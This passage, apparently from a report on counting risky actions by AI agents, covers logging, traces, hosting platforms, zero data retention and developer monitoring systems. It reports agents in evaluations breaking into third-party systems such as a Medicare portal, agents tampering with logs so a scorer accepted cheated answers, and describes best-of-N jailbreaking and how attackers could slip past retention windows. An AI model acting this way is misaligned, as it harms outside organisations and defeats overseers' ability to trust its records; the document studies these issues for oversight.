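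OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans at length. But the alert on 27 June also reached people, and they let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, and this is the change that would have made a difference that day.

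Most of the evidence about the early warnings comes from OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out May and June.

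The investigators also found that agents had tried to tamper with logs so that a scoring system would accept answers they had got by cheating (Greenblatt, 2026). There is no suggestion that the agents wanted to hide from anyone counting their actions. Still, a count based on logs can be trusted only if the agents can't change them, so a developer that wants a reliable count has to keep at least one copy of the log where its agents can't reach it.

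#### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research public spending on medicines got into non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI found out only because it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents presented to the Australian parliament, reports that the company's security team had written up the case by 12 August.

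OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, after a delay of 84 days according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026). OpenAI documented the incident just under eight weeks into that period and sent the email about four weeks later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI said it had spent those four weeks "validating and investigating the facts". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that it should have handled its response better.

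The email went to an inbox that Services Australia uses for public tips and checks once a day, so nobody read it until the following afternoon. It took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agency's own systems had not detected the agent in June and that the Australian government is investigating why. If OpenAI hadn't searched its records, there might have been no record anywhere that an agent carried out the act.

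OpenAI's account of what the agent had taken changed even after the search. The email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The statement of 28 September, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Someone who had classified the incident by seriousness in early September might have had to reclassify it before the end of the month.

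The same review found activity on three other Australian government sites, and it isn't obvious how many of the four cases should count as unauthorised access. On one site, the agents failed to get past the access controls and seem to have downloaded only public material. On another, a reporting system for health data in the state of Victoria, the agents used an access key that someone had left exposed. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the system's information the agents should have been able to reach, because that depends on the Victorian agency's policies. OpenAI can therefore have a complete record of its agents' requests and still not know whether they broke another organisation's rules.

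On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and published six reports. They did not include the Medicare incident, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. Tom's Hardware explains that cases involving a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", which is meant to protect security. This seems reasonable when the victim hasn't yet repaired the flaw, but it means that cases with outside victims are the slowest to appear in any public count.

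#### Three organisations and three companies

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin its own review two days later, on 23 July, and by the end of the next day Anthropic had found all three of its incidents. The earliest dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), so the company had held the evidence for up to about three months. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly and that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

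The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. A public registry did detect malicious software that a model had published there in one test. Its security system automatically removed the software after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems. There is no sign that the registry knew an AI model had written it. The registry would have recorded a malicious upload and Anthropic an evaluation run, and until July nobody had reason to connect the two.

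Unlike the study of API traffic, this review has a denominator. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that six had led to unauthorised access, four of them to the same organisation. That is about 1 run in 23,500. All six runs involved test environments belonging to one contractor, Irregular, so the rate in those environments must have been higher, and the review found no such cases anywhere else. The rate is also per run, not per action. In one of the six runs, the model scanned about 9,000 possible targets before it got into one company's system.

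Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This suggests that even a developer that has searched its own records can have an incomplete count.

Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's model, Gemini, got into three companies' systems in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July. Anthropic had informed Irregular of its own three cases on 27 July, so Google may have found out because Anthropic had looked for such cases, though neither company has said so. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a similar case at Meta, which said the contractor had wrongly given Meta's model access to the internet. Because the developers had hired someone else to run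 part of the test, they didn't know exactly what the agents were connected to, even in their own evaluations.

Google confirmed its three cases only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to ETV Bharat, the company saw no need for an announcement because Gemini had stopped by itself in each case, so the safety checks had worked. All three still count as risky actions, because the definition depends on what could have happened and Gemini had already entered the three companies' systems when it stopped.

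#### Whether customers' agents are easier to watch

OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of their normal safeguards to find out what the models could do at full strength. Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked what happened. OpenAI says its production systems would have flagged the evaluation as unsafe, and that in early experiments a reviewing model caught most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. If they are right, a customer's agent that tried to break into another company would be more likely to be flagged than the developers' own agents were.

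The companies ran these tests themselves, after the event, on cases they already knew about. The tests also concern attacks, which the safeguards are designed to detect, and an agent that deletes the wrong customer records does nothing that resembles an attack. In the Medicare case, the task was an ordinary research question, and the developer discovered that the agent had done anything else only through a special search eight weeks later. A search like that would be harder to run on customers' traffic, because the requests aren't linked to each other, some of the records may already be gone, and the developer doesn't know which systems its customers are allowed to use.

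## What operators, hosting platforms, users and affected third parties can see

An operator's software runs its agents' tool calls, and the operator knows which systems the agents may use because it gave them access. But the operator can count the agents' actions only if it keeps a record of them.

### Operators and their traces

The most useful record an operator can keep is a trace, which links the steps in one task. Each step has its own entry, which includes the task's number and the number of the step that triggered it. The deletion at the kitchen appliance retailer might have left an entry like this invented one.

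| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Trace number | 7F3A | Finding the other steps of the same clean-up |
| Step | 5, set off by step 4 | Confirming that the permission check came first |
| Time | 14:02:11, lasting 0.8 seconds | Matching the entry to the database's own log |
| User | The employee's account | Finding out who asked |
| Agent and model | Records assistant, version 12, and the model's name | Checking whether mistakes began after an update |
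| Tool and arguments | Delete customers; 4,100 customer numbers | Seeing what the model requested |
| Approval | Automatic, no person involved | Separating supervised actions from unsupervised ones |
| Environment | Live database | Leaving out tests |
| Result | Success; 4,100 records removed | Confirming that the deletion happened |
| Backup | Kept for 14 days | Knowing how long the retailer can undo it |

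With entries like this, the retailer could search for every successful deletion made from a live database without a person's approval, and have the count within seconds. A hosting platform couldn't run the same search because it would normally lack the approval and environment fields. The retailer could also have seen from the backup field that the repair firm's complaint, three weeks after the deletion, came a week too late to recover the data.

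Each field is there because an engineer chose to record it or a law requires it. The environment field is easy to leave out, and without it a deletion of invented patient records looks the same as a deletion of real ones. The trace number helps only if the software passes it on at every step, including to any other agents that work on the job. Otherwise, the retailer may not know which job an entry belongs to, as in Mishra and Sharad's example.

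Detailed records also have drawbacks. The full search result contains the details of 4,100 customers, so a trace that includes it holds a second copy of the data the employee wanted to get rid of. Chan and colleagues point out that more detailed logs cost more, take more expertise to analyse and raise more serious privacy concerns.

A trace usually ends when the job does, but the harm may come later. The repair firm's complaint would arrive in a customer-service inbox without a trace number, and somebody would have to work out that a clean-up three weeks earlier was the cause. Chan and colleagues say that logs may have to be kept for a significant time after the agent stops running for this reason. If a second agent continues the first one's work, someone may also have to combine both agents' logs.

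### Gaps in operators' records

An operator that uses several models can see more than any of the models' developers can. Suppose the retailer's assistant plans each job with an expensive model from one developer and writes its search commands with a cheap model from another. Each developer receives only part of the conversation, while the retailer's trace can contain all of it. But the retailer may also have bought a customer-service agent from one software company and a coding agent from another. Those vendors may hold their agents' records, in different formats and units.

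An employer's records don't identify an agent it doesn't know about. Suppose an accountant at the retailer connects a personal AI subscription to a work email account and has it chase unpaid invoices. The email system records the messages as if the accountant had typed them. The AI provider has a record of the tool calls, but under the accountant's personal account. The retailer could search all its records and report in good faith that agents had sent no emails from its accounts department.

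Operators sometimes lack logs because nobody switched them on. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, runs models from many developers on a service called Bedrock. Customers can have Bedrock save every request and response in full, along with the role that made the request. *Providing developers and data scientists with secure access to generative AI FMs*, AWS guidance in circulation in July 2024, recommends turning this logging on and says it is off by default. An operator that leaves it off will have little evidence to work from after an accident unless its own software kept records.

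Surveys could show how common these gaps are, but one from a company that sells logging software is weak evidence, because the company benefits from finding that firms don't log enough. Even a neutral survey would normally count firms instead of actions, and managers can't report agents they haven't heard of. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey of people who deploy agents, 68% of whom restrict them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervenes. That should keep many traces short enough to read, but a firm can limit an agent's steps without recording them.

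### What hosting platforms pass on to developers

A hosting platform handles all its customers' requests, often to models from many developers, so it could count tool calls the same way across customers and models. Platforms differ in what information reaches the developers, and two platforms can have nearly opposite arrangements for the same model.

Developers whose models run on Bedrock can't see prompts, responses or Bedrock's logs. AWS says it copies each developer's model and the software needed to run it into accounts that only AWS controls, and the developer can't get into those accounts. The developer presumably learns how much customers have used its model, since it has to be paid, but a bill doesn't show whether the model was deleting data or summarizing it.

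Securosis, a security research firm, says in a blog post that regulated companies and European organisations chose Bedrock because the models' developers would never see their data. It complains that AWS broke that promise, probably referring to a setting that appeared in AWS's *Data retention* in June 2026. The setting let AWS keep customers' data and share it with developers, and customers had to accept it to use certain models.

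A later version of AWS's *Data retention* describes that as a legacy setting and says that AWS doesn't share content with developers. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 must normally still let AWS keep their prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and AWS may have people review them. Anthropic requires the review as a condition of access, but AWS carries it out, so a developer can require checks for misuse of its model that it can't do itself.

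How much traffic AWS stores depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5, none to Claude Opus 4.8, and, for most OpenAI models, only traffic flagged by a classifier, with exemptions for some customers. A count of risky actions based on these records would include nearly all of Fable 5's, none of Opus 4.8's, and only the flagged ones from those OpenAI models. Google Cloud also keeps prompts and responses for Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days.

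Microsoft says that when customers use Claude through its platform, Foundry, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, even though the computing takes place in Microsoft's cloud. The trade publication InfoQ (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reports that automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's safety staff to review. But when Microsoft hosts another developer's model as a ready-made service, it processes the prompts and outputs itself. If two retailers ran identical assistants on Claude, one through Foundry and one through Bedrock, Anthropic would process every request made through Foundry but would not see those made through Bedrock.

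A platform that receives the requests may also bar its staff from reading them. AWS says it designed Bedrock to keep its staff away from customers' content, except for abuse checks. A program could still count tool calls, but staff couldn't freely open the conversations to check whether a deletion was risky.

### Routing services

Some operators send their requests to a routing company, which picks a model for each request and forwards it to whoever hosts that model. If the routing company uses its own account with the host, the host may be unable to tell whether a thousand tool calls came from one operator or many. The routing company knows which operator sent each request and can compare models from different developers.

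Stein cites a study of OpenRouter, one such service, in which tool-calling by agents rose to about 15% of all tokens by late 2025. This figure is a share of text, not a number of calls. A router's records also overlap with those of the hosts, so adding the two would count the same calls twice.

### The user's view

Users see what they asked for, whatever the agent asks them to approve, and the result. Kolt analyses this as information asymmetry, an economics term for one side of a relationship knowing more than the other. In his example, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. Kolt asks how often the agent should report back or seek consent, and whether it may hand some of the work to other agents. A user who received only a monthly balance would not know how often the agent had made purchases, changed prices or messaged suppliers.

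Approvals give the user only a partial count of risky actions, because the product asks about only certain actions. In Claude Code, for example, a settings file permits or blocks particular tools, while the user must review potentially risky general tools, such as one that fetches data from websites. Stein expects this review to become arduous as agents rely more on general tools. One approval may cover a single small payment or a command that changes a thousand files, so the number of approvals isn't a good measure of risk even when users read every request. Many experienced Claude Code users also turn approvals off.

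A user can also miss steps because the result looks normal. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded how seven browsing agents filled in forms on a test website. One agent, Skyvern, repeatedly typed some text, deleted all of it and typed something equivalent, possibly because it was trying several versions. A user who saw only the completed flight booking would not know this. It hardly matters for a flight, but on a website that saves entries as the visitor types, the company would already have received the discarded versions.

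The user knows what the request meant, while the other parties can only guess. The retailer's employee knows what "old" was supposed to mean. Until someone asks the employee, the retailer can't tell from even a detailed trace whether the agent deleted the right customers.

### What websites can tell about their visitors

Affected third parties see an agent's action only when it reaches them, and it often looks like a person's. Browsing agents use real browsers, and some run on the user's computer, so the website receives an ordinary browser name and a home internet address. An agent can identify itself, for instance by cryptographically signing its requests, but this is voluntary and many don't.

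Wang and colleagues tested whether a website could recognise agents anyway. They built a site with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, ran each of the seven agents through 1,000 tasks, and collected data on 546 more tasks done by 56 students. A script recorded each visitor's browser details, typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

Browser details alone could not distinguish all the agents, because several had identical ones. Their behaviour revealed much more. Some agents pasted whole answers into a form at once, and others pressed keys only a few milliseconds apart. ChatGPT's agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with Control-V instead of the Mac's Command-V. A classifier that used all the features made no mistakes on the visits held back for testing. The commercial system from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, detected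 only one of the seven agents.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for six agents, some human visitors and three traditional crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages automatically. The paper's system also used the technical details of each connection, and it identified every type of visitor correctly, but it needed more than three requests to do so. After three, its score on a measure that combines missed and false detections was a little over 60%, and an agent can do something risky in that many requests.

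False alarms would be a bigger problem on a real website, where nearly all visitors may be human, than on a test site. Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of their data for testing, which would be about 109 of the students' visits. Even with no errors in 109 visits, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 2.7% at the 95% confidence level. At that 2.7% rate, a shop with a million visits from people and 1,000 from agents in a month would mistake about 27,000 human visits for agent visits and report about 28 times as many agent visits as it really had.

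The detection methods may also stop working if developers make their agents type more like people. Even a perfect classifier would identify only the product, such as ChatGPT's agent, and not the person who gave the instruction. A shop that receives 300 fraudulent orders from the same product can't tell from the typing whether it is dealing with one criminal or 300 customers whose agents malfunctioned.

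Most figures for AI traffic on the web don't measure how many risky actions AI systems take. Wang and colleagues quote a Cloudflare estimate that AI bots made up 8.7% of traffic to web pages in 2025. That includes programs that gather training data or look things up for chatbots, as well as agents that fill in forms and buy things.

The share was far higher at one small organisation, the Community Science Institute, which publishes data on water quality in New York State. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) examined 20 days of the institute's server logs and estimated that AI crawlers and other bots made up 80–95% of the traffic, based partly on how regularly the requests arrived. The bots slowed the site down for human visitors. But downloading a table of water samples doesn't delete anything or spend money, so neither figure can stand in for a count of risky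 actions.

### Published tools and payments

Companies that build tools specifically for agents can recognize agents' requests more easily than websites can, because they can expect most requests to those tools to come from agents. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. A developer publishes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools.

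Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 such tools from 19,388 public servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them by whether they read information, help with reasoning or change something outside the agent. Stein calls the last kind action tools. Fourteen human reviewers labelled samples and agreed with Claude 81% of the time.

The share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because people downloaded more tools that control a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But most action tools were for medium-stakes work, such as editing files.

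These numbers show what people have given agents the means to do, but not how often agents do it. Somebody may install a payment tool and never use it, or use it 10,000 times. Setting up the same coding agent on a new machine can add another download, while a tool that a company has built into its chatbot may add none. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers and presents them as a rough guide to trends.

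The shift towards action tools also depends on Stein's assumption that each download of a server represents one use of every tool on it. Stein assumes this because the package registries count downloads only for whole servers. If a server has six tools that change files and four that read them, each download counts as 60% action, even if agents use the reading tools nine times out of ten. The true share of actions could have risen by much more or much less than the estimate from downloads.

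The growth of browser tools also makes the list of tools less informative. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has one obvious use, but a tool that controls a browser can be used to read the news, buy a sofa or close a bank account. Finding out what it was used for requires a record from the website or the operator.

For payments, the natural measure would be the share of all transactions that agents make. Stein recommends that future monitoring in finance track this share, and the study was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. But a payment can carry the customer's usual card details whether the customer or an agent placed the order. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent identifier could be visible to the bank, the other party to the transaction, or both. Until agents use one consistently, payment networks can count payments and their amounts exactly but have to guess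 how many came from agents.

### Whether operators should hold the count

One view is that operators are best placed to count risky actions, because only they see whether an action was carried out. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) make a similar division in their list of data that governments could request. Hosting platforms would report the volume of use by sector and region, and companies that build applications would report what people use the applications for and how much the applications use tools.

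Operators, storage services and banks all see actions that AI systems execute, but a storage service or bank sees only the actions that reach its own service. An operator can have a deletion, a payment and an email in one trace, along with the instruction and the approval, and it often needs all of these to judge which actions were risky.

No operator sees beyond its own deployment. A total would require collecting figures from every operator in the same unit, including small firms that never turned on their logs and firms whose staff use agents in secret. Asking the hosting platforms would be much less work, and they would also have the requests of operators that keep no records. Chan and colleagues thought in 2024 that companies serving agents and models to users probably accounted for a substantial fraction of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through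 them. The platforms' figures would still leave out operators that run models on their own hardware.

The reply seems right about who could produce a total, but a total from hosting platforms would count only requests. If the platforms reported a billion requests to delete something, they would still need operators to tell them how many deletions ran and how many of those were on live data.

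## What zero data retention deletes and what it leaves

A hosting platform can count risky actions only in records it still has. Some business customers, especially in finance, health care and law, don't want the platform to keep their requests, so several providers offer them zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this as a promise not to retain a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request.

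A zero data retention promise applies to the text of prompts and responses. It doesn't apply to the customer's bill or stop the customer from keeping a full record of its own.

### Content, labels, saved data and bills

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, according to its developer documentation. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. The logs can include prompts, responses, and the labels that classifiers attach to them.

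Some features also have to save data to work, such as one that lets an assistant resume a conversation the next day. OpenAI calls this data "application state". Another category, "system data", includes usage statistics and billing information but no customer content.

Customers can apply for two stricter arrangements. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps content out of the abuse logs but lets features save application state as usual. ZDR also keeps content out of the logs and stops OpenAI's two main text interfaces from saving responses, even if the customer's software requests it. If the kitchen appliance retailer ran its assistant on an OpenAI model, the three arrangements would work roughly as follows.

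| Data | The retailer's example | Default | Modified Abuse Monitoring | ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content in abuse logs | The 4,100 customers and the tool call to delete them | Up to 30 days | Not kept | Not kept |
| Safety labels | Probably "no misuse found" | Up to 30 days | Possibly kept, since the exclusion is for content | Possibly kept, for the same reason |
| Application state | A saved conversation | Depends on the feature, often 30 days or until the customer deletes it | Same as the default | Not kept by eligible features, but others may keep it |
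| System data | The account, the number of tokens, the bill | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The last column has an important gap for agents. The retailer's own software runs the assistant, so OpenAI would keep none of the content under ZDR. But OpenAI also has a dedicated interface for agents, which isn't eligible for ZDR and keeps application state until the customer deletes it. A retailer with ZDR that used this interface might still leave OpenAI with a detailed record of what its agent did. If the agent also used a tool on another company's MCP server, that company could keep whatever its own policy allowed.

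ZDR has further exceptions. When a request runs in the background, OpenAI stores the response for roughly ten minutes so the customer's software can collect it. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that a classifier flags as such and has people review them. OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must tell the customer in writing beforehand, and its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag.

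Microsoft's *enable zero data retention*, an answer on the company's help site, explains that ZDR for OpenAI models on Azure affects only what the platform stores and reviews. The customer's own application logs, traces and chat histories are unchanged. An operator with ZDR can therefore still count its agents' deletions if it keeps its own logs.

### Counting after the content has gone

The billing data that remains under zero data retention doesn't show what the text was for, so a developer that wants to count deletions by AI systems has to count them as they pass through its systems.

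Counting risky actions without keeping the text is technically easy. The developer's servers handle every response, so a program could add one to a counter whenever the model called a tool with "delete" in its name, then discard the text. The year's total, perhaps 40 million, wouldn't reveal anything about any individual customer.

Nobody could correct this figure afterwards, though, if it turned out that many of the calls had reached test databases or that a popular "delete" tool only moved files to a bin. The developer also couldn't tell how many of the 40 million were repeated attempts at the same deletion. Someone with the text could settle at least some of these questions.

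A tally also covers only the kinds of action that somebody thought to count in advance. Suppose researchers discover that agents often give other agents access rights that never expire, and that criminals have begun to exploit this. A developer with a year of stored requests could search them to find out whether the practice was growing. With 30 days of requests, it could count only the past month's cases. With ZDR, it could count only from the day it added the new category, and it could never find out how many such rights its customers' agents had already granted.

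The 2026 incidents show that 30 days may be too short as well. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal on 19 June. OpenAI found out only through a review it began after learning, on 20 July, that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It could trace the intrusion because the agent was its own and it had kept the records. If a customer's agent had done the same under the default terms, the 30 days would normally have run out on 19 July, a day before OpenAI had any reason to look. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, and its review began on 23 July.

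Thirty days can be enough when harm is discovered sooner. The repair firm in the retailer's story noticed the missing customers after three weeks, so the provider would have had the request for about nine more days.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

ZDR became publicly disputed in 2026 because Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by 2 April the company had completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A new rule took effect on 9 June that requires 30 days' retention of all prompts and outputs for what Anthropic calls "Mythos-class" models, on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

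These include Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with more safeguards and is generally available. Ordinary consumers weren't affected because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Anthropic's *Covered Models* has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models, the latest on 9 November, and describes the 30 days as a minimum. Anthropic didn't extend the rule to the latest version of its Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

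Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 1 in 500 chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who sends 300 has about a 45% chance of success.

A developer could notice 300 blocked requests from one account by counting safety labels, so this example isn't the strongest one for keeping content. Detecting misuse without the text is harder when no single request looks suspicious. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a series of questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. A thief with a stolen access key may also send requests that look normal individually and are unusual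 only for that customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company has seen misuse involving stolen business credentials.

The argument supports keeping content for some period, but not necessarily 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic says only that it needs the data for a "meaningful" period. An attacker who knew the limit could spread an operation over three months so that no 30-day window contained more than a third of it.

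Under the rule, Anthropic's staff could not read the conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open one, for example after an automated system had flagged it, and a log they could not alter recorded each time they did. The rule was still a large improvement for anyone who wants a count of risky actions. Anthropic or the cloud company that ran the model kept the full text of what business customers' agents were asking to do with these models for a month, and software could have counted the deletions, payments and emails before the text expired.

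### What customers had against it

Many of the customers that objected had legal or contractual reasons. A law firm has to keep its clients' privileged documents confidential, and a bank has to control who sees information that could move share prices. Drug companies have similar rules for safety reports. Anthropic acknowledges that letting one more company store sensitive data is a lot of work for a business, which has to notify its customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing.

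A stored copy can also leak. A thief who breaks into a provider can take 30 days of conversations if the provider keeps them that long, and much less if it has deleted them. For a hospital, a leak may be a much more concrete risk than its own staff using a model to plan a cyberattack.

Some evidence suggests that providers don't always treat prompts as customers expect. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the routing company OpenRouter dropped three AI providers after researchers found that some prompts had been exposed or had passed through undisclosed third parties. OpenRouter also removed 125 endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests for a model, from the list of those eligible for ZDR. This doesn't show how common the problem is or that OpenAI or Anthropic broke a promise. But customers ordinarily can't check that a provider has deleted something.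 Content that everyone involved believes is gone could still exist at a company they have never heard of, putting the customer at risk without helping anyone count risky actions.

Both sides also had commercial interests. According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic had predicted in a report that the rule would be unpopular and put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow". A company that expects to lose customers over a safety measure probably believes in it, though this doesn't show the measure was necessary. OpenAI could win those customers by continuing to offer zero data retention.

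The two positions were closer than they looked. Help Net Security interprets customers as objecting to who would review their data, not to review itself. The customers already monitored their employees for security, and many wanted help monitoring agents.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative on 19 August, ten weeks after Anthropic's rule took effect. It agreed with Anthropic that safety systems sometimes need to look at several requests together, but said in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that it can get this context over time without giving up zero data retention.

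With Private Safety Processing, the customer stores its prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests there for signs of misuse, such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards or coordination between accounts. They also look for agents that have gone beyond their instructions, for example by continuing after the user told them to stop.

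When the software finds something, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity. OpenAI can use that to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't read the conversation. The customer can investigate in its own systems and may choose to send OpenAI some of the content, perhaps to appeal a decision. The existing exception for images of child abuse still applies.

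OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its documentation now lists the system as "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" and refers customers to the white paper for some of the details. In another version, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content itself in encrypted logs, and nobody at the company may review that content unless the law requires it. In the August preview, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to content it stored for them.

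Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep both flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, according to the documentation for at least one interface. OpenAI could learn little about ordinary deletions from the flagged content, because almost none of them would be flagged. If the sample is random, it could include deletions in their normal proportion, and OpenAI could then estimate how many there were among all the requests.

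CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who says that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the developer the alert. He notes that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. He also warns that Private Safety Processing isn't a forensic record, so customers will need their own records to reconstruct an incident.

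### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Anthropic says more than 100 customers helped design it, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These are large organisations with security departments, so their views may not represent those of a 20-person company.

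Suppose a bank uses Claude Fable 5.2 to investigate fraud. After the model answers a request, the system transfers the prompt and response to storage in the bank's own cloud account. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The 30-day retention rule still applies, but the bank stores the data and holds the encryption keys.

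Anthropic's software then searches a rolling window of the bank's traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that do more than their users intended. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software would run "occasional 15-minute scans". Anthropic had not said in September how much traffic the window would cover, so it was hard to judge how slowly an attacker would have to work to avoid detection. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data never leaves its environment.

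If the software finds a possible threat, it creates what Anthropic calls a "Safety Case". This contains a category of harm, the case's status and the numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The bank's security staff investigate. Abdullahi reports that on Anthropic's own platform they have seven days to respond.

According to the September announcement, flags would go directly to customers. By November, Metz was reporting that Anthropic would also receive an alert but would not have access to the related data.

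It is less clear how much of the stored data the bank itself can read. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) says, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the stored records may include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. Abdullahi says the security team reviews the flagged transcripts. Both could be true if the staff use the transcript numbers to find the conversations in the bank's own logs. In that case, a customer without such logs could own and pay to store a month of complete records but be unable to count the deletions in them.

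The main features of the two systems are close.

| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Storage that the customer controls | The customer's own cloud account, for 30 days |
| Who controls the keys | Customer | Customer |
| What the software examines | Related requests | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the customer receives | A full alert | A Safety Case with the category, status and transcript numbers |
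| What the developer receives | The category and severity of the alert | An alert and other metadata |
| Who reviews the content | Customer | Customer |

Abdullahi lists several things that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards doesn't cover, including uploaded files, the containers in which agents run code, and session data from Claude Managed Agents. It also did not yet support Microsoft's platform when the beta opened.

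Anthropic exempts eligible organisations from the 30-day rule by giving them temporary ZDR on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 until they can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The arrangement covers their own internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but there is no stored content in which to look for patterns across requests, the problem the 30-day rule was meant to solve.

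### Private inference

Under all of these arrangements, the company running the model has access to the text while the model processes it. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing an early version of private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company during processing as well as afterwards.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, Private Stack, discusses some of the technologies that could make this possible. Confidential computing lets a processor decrypt data only inside a protected area that even the machine's owner can't inspect. Remote attestation lets a customer verify what software is running in that area. Tetali argues that such tools can support strong safeguards without routine human access to the data, but also lists unsolved difficulties, including how to handle appeals and incidents.

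Private inference would make a running tally harder. An engineer at OpenAI could no longer just add a counter to the servers that handle responses, because those servers would receive only encrypted text. The counter would have to run inside the protected area and send out only a number. Customers might accept this, and remote attestation could let them check that the program does nothing else. But the developer would have to plan the count before the requests arrived, and would probably have to persuade its customers first.

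### Alerts without a total

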